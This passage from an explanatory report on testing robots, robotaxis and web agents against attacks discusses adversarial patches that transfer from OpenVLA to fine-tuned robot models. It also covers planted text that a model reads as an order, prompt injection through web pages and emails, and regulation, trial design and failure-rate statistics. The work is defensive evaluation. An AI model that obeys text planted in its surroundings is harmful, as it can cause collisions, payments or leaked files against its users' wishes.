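The most striking result, 5.8%, assumes a well-placed attacker, because the patch was made using a version of OpenVLA already trained on one of the target's four sets of tasks. The last column better represents an attacker who has the base model but none of the company's data. In that column, the two kinds of OpenVLA-OFT target still failed about 60% and 39% of their tasks, compared with 2% and 3% without a patch. The comparison did not include a random patch on these targets, so some of the increase in failures may come from having any unfamiliar square in view.

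An attack's effect also depends on how the model was fine-tuned. One of the 2024 attacks by Wang and colleagues, developed on the base model, caused versions with ordinary fine-tuning to fail every task. The same attack was much less effective against the OpenVLA-OFT models, which were fine-tuned with a newer method and kept success rates of 65% and 84.5%. The newer attack then restored part of the lost effect. A company therefore can't assume that its own fine-tuning has removed a weakness just because an older patch no longer works.

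Lu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why weaknesses survive. Suppose the target's internal description of an image, g(x), is roughly a linear function of the base model's description, z(x), so that g(x) = z(x)A + e(x), where e(x) is the part that doesn't fit. If a patch changes z by Δz, the change in g satisfies

‖Δg‖ ≥ σ‖Δz‖ − ε.

Here σ is the smallest factor by which A can scale a vector, and ε is the most that the patch can change e(x). If σ is well above zero and ε is small, a large disturbance in the base model guarantees a large one in the target. But in the reported measurements, a linear function explained only about 65% of the variation in the target's description, and a disturbed description doesn't always make the task fail. The argument therefore makes transfer plausible but can't be used to predict a success rate.

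Liu, Lin and colleagues provide good evidence that a company should not rely on an unrelated base model for protection, even though the π0 results might suggest it could. They adapted the earlier method to FastWAM, put the patch under the target object, and reduced π0's success to 49%. Their own method reduced it to 24%. The source model and the patch's position had both changed, so it is unclear which made the difference. Hui Lu and Yi Yu worked on both studies, so an independent team should repeat the comparison.

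Evidence of transfer to real robots is sparse. Lu and colleagues tried three tasks three times each with the patch in view. The robot failed all nine trials, but that result is consistent with a true failure rate as low as 72%. They saw no effect of the patch's position, which conflicts with the much larger simulated comparison in *One Patch, Many Policies*. They also note that path smoothing and the robot's mechanical design can partly compensate for wrong decisions.

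Published weights therefore make a grey-box attacker realistic, and grey-box access is enough to do considerable harm in simulation. A white-box attacker is realistic if the company uses the published model unchanged, or if someone can extract the finished model from a robot they own, as researchers extracted code from Tesla's Autopilot computer.

### Misleading text in the surroundings

Text can mislead a robot without any computed pattern. Liu, Guo and colleagues distinguish planted text from patches, though the two may look similar to a bystander. A patch disturbs the image, so the model misperceives the scene. The model reads planted text correctly but wrongly treats it as an order. Better vision may therefore help against a patch but could make planted text more effective. Text can also mislabel an object without giving any order, in which case the model errs in recognizing the object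 rather than in deciding whose orders to follow.

Planting text is the easiest method for an attacker. It requires no gradients or special equipment, and the same words might work on several models because developers train them all to follow written instructions. On the points scale in ISO/SAE 21434, writing a sign would score close to zero for the expertise and equipment required.

The risk that a machine will obey writing in its surroundings is greatest where a general-purpose vision-language model plans in words and passes its plan to a controller. A conventional driverless car reads traffic signs, but it has no component that would obey a written sentence. A model such as OpenVLA receives its instruction separately from the image and learned its movements from robot demonstrations, so it may ignore writing in the scene. The patch studies don't show whether it does, because their patterns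 were not written orders.

Tests on stored images can show whether planted text changes a model's answer or plan, but not whether a robot would carry out the plan. Liu, Guo and colleagues cite *BadRobot*, a study of robots controlled by language models, as finding that refusing a request in words does not ensure safe action.

### Comparison with agents that read web pages

Someone who can edit a product listing or post a comment can plant text for a web-browsing software agent to read. Like someone who leaves a sign in a robot's path, this attacker controls part of the agent's surroundings but not the user or the model.

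Robots controlled by language models share the models' underlying weakness. A model receives the user's request and the planted text in one stream and can't reliably tell which has authority. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that adaptive attackers defeated most of the language-model defences they tested, and the same probably applies to robots. A robot that ignores a fixed list of planted sentences may still obey a new one. Liu, Guo and colleagues recommend recording where each piece of information came from and what authority it has. They also warn that long-term memory can make a brief attack persistent. A robot that stores what it reads could act on a sign that is no longer there.

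Distance and legibility are much greater obstacles to text-based attacks on robots than on web agents. A web agent can receive every character exactly, whereas a robot has to read the text through a camera. Lu and colleagues used images 224 pixels wide. If such an image covers 60 degrees and a letter must be about 10 pixels tall to be readable, the letter has to be about 5 centimetres tall at 1 metre and 15 centimetres at 3 metres. For a car camera with 1,920 pixels across the same angle, it would have to be about 6 centimetres tall at 10 metres and 24 centimetres at 40 metres.

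Patches also become less effective with distance, because doubling the distance cuts a patch's share of the image to a quarter. In Lu and colleagues' tests on the four separately trained models, the robots completed 21% of tasks when the patch covered 10% of the image and 80% when it covered 3%.

Planting text in a robot's surroundings is harder to do at scale than planting it on a web page. Somebody has to put up a sign in person, and it reaches only the machines that pass it, whereas a web page can reach every agent that opens it and its author can be in another country. Text that a robot's camera can read is also usually legible to anyone standing nearby, while planted text on a web page can be invisible to people. This visibility offers less protection in a warehouse at night or in a home where the owner is out.

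An attacker can privately practice on a web agent by using the same commercial product as the victims. Practicing ways to mislead a robot is harder, because it requires the same robot, or at least its model, and a similar scene. The difference is smaller when a company builds its robot on a published model, because attackers can get that model too.

Many purchases and bookings made by software agents can be cancelled, though some of their actions, such as sending a private file to a stranger, are irreversible. A robot can't undo dropping a glass or striking someone. A web agent can wait for its user to approve a payment, and a robot arm can often stop safely and ask, but a drone in flight or a car in traffic may have to act before anyone can answer.

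## Choosing the threat model for a robustness evaluation

Attacks that use a roadside laser, a printed sign, a stolen password or a sentence on a web page require different tests, and few evaluators have the resources to run them all thoroughly. Laws and standards narrow the choice less than a manufacturer might expect, because they direct carmakers to consider attacks but mostly leave open how much the attacker knows, can reach and can spend.

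### What rules and guidance require

Carmakers must already follow *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), UNECE's cybersecurity rules for vehicles. In the EU, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from VCA, Britain's vehicle approval agency.

The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that considers every threat in an annex and any other relevant risk. The approval authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has skipped a listed threat. The authority also tests a sample of the vehicle's protections, concentrating on risks the manufacturer rated high. Analysts can rate the feasibility of a stop-sign sticker attack anywhere from low to high by changing one assumption about the attacker's knowledge, so this assumption may determine whether anyone outside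 the company tests for the attack.

The annex lists only one kind of attacker, staff who abuse their privileges, and otherwise describes methods. Three entries come close to the attacks on perception described earlier: false satellite-navigation messages, interference with sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. No entry mentions an altered road sign or a pattern computed to mislead a model. The listed remedy for false messages is to check that messages are authentic, which a car can't do with an ordinary stop sign. A pending amendment summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would exempt some low-risk equipment from further assessment, but the summary mentions no change to the list of threats.

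*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. Providers must address adversarial examples, among other attacks, "where appropriate". The protection must suit the circumstances and the risks, but the article doesn't specify whether the third party has a copy of the model or can reach the sensors. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but they don't have to declare how often attacks succeed. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. (2024) identified shortcomings in these provisions and hoped to inform the standards that will add detail to them.

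Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, either. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and under the new wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few articles, not including Article 15, apply to products with their own approval rules, such as motor vehicles. Instead, the European Commission's *Article 109* requires future vehicle-approval rules to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the same amendment moved machinery into the same group as motor vehicles, which affects industrial robots. For high-risk AI in the remaining regulated products, the obligations start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

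Evaluators can describe a threat model using NIST's March 2025 taxonomy, which classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. It lists six capabilities, such as controlling training data, changing the inputs to a finished model or sending it queries. It calls black-box attacks the most practical and recommends white-box attacks for testing the worst case. NIST leaves the acceptable level of risk to each organisation because it depends on the application. Evaluators of embodied systems have to distinguish for themselves between an attacker who puts a sticker on a sign and one who edits a car's camera feed, because the taxonomy counts both as changing the model's input.

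ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, takes a safety engineering approach. Its stated scope covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, but does not mention attackers. It leaves hazard and risk analysis to other standards and calls for a project-specific argument from each manufacturer. A safety engineer could still treat a misread sign as an inadequate output, whether a sticker or mud caused the error.

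ISO also lists this specification as due for revision. Its *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, a full standard on general requirements, was at an early stage in October 2026. A separate project, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began in June. A manufacturer planning tests in late 2026 therefore can't take its definition of the attacker from any of these documents.

### A procedure for choosing

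The evaluator can begin by describing the harm as a physical event, such as "the car enters the junction without stopping" or "the car blocks a lane for ten minutes", rather than a possible cause, such as "the detector misses the sign". Listing collisions and obstructions separately helps because a safeguard against one can make the other more likely. For example, a car that slows down when its LiDAR data looks suspicious may avoid a collision but obstruct traffic.

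The next step is to list who could want each harm and what they would gain. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* assumes that attackers act only if the benefit exceeds the cost. The benefit may be publicity or amusement, as it was for the people who stopped driverless taxis with cones and fake orders. The list should also include insiders and attackers with a different target, such as a navy jamming satellite signals near a delivery drone. A severe harm should stay on the list even if it has no obvious attacker, because motives can change.

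For each harm, the evaluator then finds the easiest way to cause it and tests that first. NIST reports that the identity-checking service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of somebody else. If a machine fails against methods this simple, its makers should fix that weakness before paying for a more elaborate test. If it passes, the evaluator can ask whether the same safeguard would stop a computed attack. For example, a map may help with hidden signs but not with false ones.

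The evaluator needs to choose the attacker's knowledge and access separately. A stranger with a leaked model knows a lot about the system but has no access to the car, while a mechanic may have access to the car but know little about the model. Once access is fixed, testing an attacker with full knowledge first can save work. If a thorough search finds no successful attack, the evaluator has less reason to repeat it with a less informed attacker. If the search finds one, a second test with partial knowledge shows whether the attack depends on leaked information.

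The level of testing depends on the harm being evaluated. Component tests are practical for trying many attacks, but a claim about collisions or blocked lanes requires a closed-loop test. Liu, Guo and colleagues recommend three levels for robots: large repeatable tests in a simulator, then tests with realistic sensor conditions, then trials on a real robot. For dangerous trials, they advise low speed and force, soft targets and an emergency stop that works independently of the robot. These precautions limit what a trial can prove, since a collision at walking pace provides little evidence about braking from 40 miles per hour.

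The last step is to decide when the choice expires. Regulation 155 offers some ready-made dates, because manufacturers must report on new attacks at least once a year and renew the certificate for their security processes every three years. They must also tell the approval authority about changes that affect a vehicle's cybersecurity performance. An evaluator could add three more triggers:

- a new detector, tracker or sensor
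- a leak of the model
- a published attack that overcomes an obstacle the threat model relied on.

Three years is too long to rely on an attacker's lack of equipment, because LiDAR attacks overcame pulse fingerprinting in two.

### A worked example for a robotaxi service

Suppose a company runs 200 driverless taxis in one city, at up to 40 miles per hour. Each car has cameras, LiDAR and a detailed map, and staff in a control room can help a car that gets stuck. The company wants to prevent collisions, missed stop signs and blocked roads. The table sets out three tiers of attacker. Its limits and trial numbers are examples, not regulatory requirements.

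| | Anyone | Prepared outsider | Well-funded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Cones, blocked lanes, missing or covered signs | Printed signs and patches | Equipment that interferes with LiDAR or satellite navigation |
| Knowledge | What any passer-by can see | Published attacks and public models, but not the company's model | Full knowledge of the sensors and driving software |
| Access | Next to a car or sign for a few minutes | Signs and roadside overnight | Roadside, with a clear view of the passing car |
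| Test level | Closed-loop on a track | Component tests to choose designs, then closed-loop on a track | Bench tests of each sensor, then closed-loop with soft targets |
| Pass criterion | The car stays clear of people and traffic, alerts staff, and moves within five minutes of the obstruction's removal | The car stops at every real stop sign and never brakes hard for a false one | The car never touches the target; a controlled stop is acceptable |
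| Trials | 300 | 300 | 30 |

The first-tier criterion covers where the car stops and how soon it can leave. The car doesn't have to ignore a cone, because most cones mark real roadworks. Customer accounts and remote commands need a separate security test, since bogus orders and stolen passwords don't involve the car's perception.

The prepared outsider doesn't know the company's model, but has time to try more than one design. A test with a single patch would be too lenient, because most of the altered signs that Wang and colleagues tried failed even on the one vulnerable car. The company could print 60 designs, including published ones, and drive past each five times.

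The well-funded team knows everything about the car but can't open it or change its software, so the test measures what someone can do from the roadside. A controlled stop counts as a pass in this tier because the harm being tested is a collision. The evaluator should still record every stop, since a team that wanted to embarrass the company would count a stop as a success.

All three tiers also need runs without an attack, because a car that never moved would hit nothing and pass most of the criteria. Liu, Guo and colleagues make the same point about defences that stop attacks by refusing to act, and recommend reporting false stops, delays and completed tasks alongside the attack's success rate. The company might require the car to finish 297 of 300 attack-free runs without an unnecessary stop.

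### How much a run of passes proves

Suppose the car has a probability p of failing in each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For larger values of n, this is close to 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
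| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three passes prove very little, since a car that fails half the time would still pass three runs in a row one time in eight. Thirty passes rule out frequent failures but not occasional ones.

The number of trials should depend on how often cars will meet the attack. If the fleet expects λ encounters a year and the company can tolerate h failures a year, the failure rate must not exceed h/λ. With no failures in the test, the company needs about

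n = 3λ/h

trials. Suppose it expects 200 encounters a year with cones and blocked lanes and can tolerate two unsafe stops. It needs 3 × 200 / 2 = 300 trials. For one encounter a year with a laser and a tolerance of one collision in ten years, it needs 3 × 1 / 0.1 = 30. Nobody has reliable figures for λ, particularly for lasers, so the company should publish its guess. If the guess is ten times too low, so is the number of trials.

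When an attack stays in place, vehicles can encounter it many times. If two signs are altered each year and 50 taxis pass each one before someone removes it, the fleet has 100 encounters a year. If the company tolerates one missed stop a year, it again needs 300 trials.

The 1% upper bound assumes that the 300 trials are independent, but five passes by the same printed sign may not be. In Harman's 2019 track test, signs that fooled the car did so on almost every lap. If the design alone decides the outcome, 60 designs give only 60 independent results, and the upper bound rises to 5%. At two altered signs a year, the company might then see one that fools the car about once a decade, followed by up to 50 missed stops. The company could then lower the bound by printing more designs, but not by adding laps past the same ones.

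The company should also decide in advance how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. To show that the failure rate is below 10%, it needs 29 trials with no failures or 46 with one. It can't plan for 29, see a failure, and keep driving until the figures look better, because this gives a bad car extra chances to pass. If engineers repair the fault instead, the count starts again.

Good cars can also fail a demanding test. A car that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, and one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 74% chance. A company that wants to pass reliably therefore needs a car that fails much less often than the limit it is trying to prove, or a larger test that allows a few failures.

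The 95% bound applies only to the designs and conditions the testers sampled, and an adaptive attacker will look for others that work better. Testers who search for the most effective attack design should measure it again in new trials, because its success in the search may have been partly due to chance.

### A shorter version for a software agent

The same steps work for an agent that shops and answers email on a user's behalf. The harms might be an unwanted payment or a private file sent to a stranger, and a fraudster could profit from either. The easiest route may be a stolen password or a message that deceives the user, so the company should test its protections against these before testing the model. The fraudster could then try planting text in an email or product page.

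This attacker has access to the page but not to the user's instructions. They don't know the model's weights, but they can practise on the same product through their own account. The tester should therefore be free to revise the attack text after each attempt. A fixed list of known attacks would miss attacks developed this way, as Nasr and colleagues showed with language-model defences.

A closed-loop test runs the complete agent with dummy accounts and counts a failure only if the payment or file is sent. It should also record cases where the agent agreed to the request but a later safeguard blocked the action. Each trial takes few resources, so 3,000 is a reasonable number. If none fail, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, which could still mean 100 victims if 100,000 agents read the page. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the agent's tools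 or its permissions.

### Three ways to spend the same budget

Suppose the robotaxi company has 100 days for testing. Supporters of the three views might divide them as follows. The figures are invented to show each view's priorities.

| Work | Strongest attacker | Likeliest attacker | Whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones, blocked lanes and damaged signs | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Copies of published patches | 10 | 25 | 20 |
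| New attacks designed with full knowledge | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Interference with sensors | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Repeat tests after changes to the car | 10 | 15 | 20 |

An evaluator who worries about the strongest attacker would spend half the time searching for weaknesses with full access to the car's models and defences. This search needs many different attacks but few repeats, because one success proves that a weakness exists. An evaluator who starts from the likeliest attacker would instead repeat a small set of ordinary attacks often enough to estimate how the fleet will perform against them. An advocate of whole-machine testing would spread the time more evenly but run nearly every test in closed loop, and would vary the tracker, sensors and braking to find which part prevents harm.

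The two sides would probably disagree most about the third row. Supporters of the likeliest-attacker view would object that the 50 days spent on new attacks could go to problems the cars already meet. Supporters of worst-case testing would answer that the company can learn about cones from its daily operations, whereas a hidden weakness in the detector may not show up until someone exploits it.

All three would do some of each kind of work. In this example, the smallest figures in each row add up to 45 days that nobody disputes. They should also agree on method, since each needs untouched signs for comparison, a record of both the detector's output and the car's movement, and new tests after an important change. An attack found through full knowledge is a natural candidate for a track test, whatever the evaluator thinks of the attacker who might use it.

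### What a usable success rate needs

A report that an attack "succeeds 90% of the time" is of little use to another evaluator, because the figure could refer to video frames, printed signs or drives past a junction. Liu, Guo and colleagues recommend reporting normal performance, success at each stage, transfer to other systems, persistence, physical conditions, and the attacker's costs and access. For a vehicle or robot, the report should state:

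- The harm tested and the exact event that counted as a success for the attacker.
- The version of the machine, including its sensors, tracker and any safeguards that were switched on.
- What the attacker knew about the model and, separately, about the rest of the machine.
- What the attacker could touch or alter, for how long, and from where.
- The hours, money and queries spent on preparation, and how many designs the testers tried and discarded.
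- The rung of test, with the speeds, distances, lighting and weather.
- The number of trials and successes, with the unit counted and the number of different designs, places and days.
- Results for the same machine with no attack, and with a harmless alteration of the same size.
- What stopped the attacks that failed, if the testers know.
- The date or event after which the result needs review.

Reporting the discarded attack designs matters because they can change what a result means. Harman's success rate, for example, applies to an attacker who can screen designs first. Reporting results without an attack matters just as much, because in the 2023 stop-sign tests one detector missed untouched signs almost as often as altered ones.

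A usable result for the imaginary robotaxi might read: "The car made 300 daytime approaches at 30 miles per hour to signs altered with 60 printed designs, all made without knowledge of the car's model. It failed to stop on two of them. It stopped on all 300 approaches to untouched signs." If the approaches were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2.1%. The report should also say whether both failures involved the same design. If they did, the company can study that design and may have only one weakness to repair. Failures on two different designs would suggest a broader problem.
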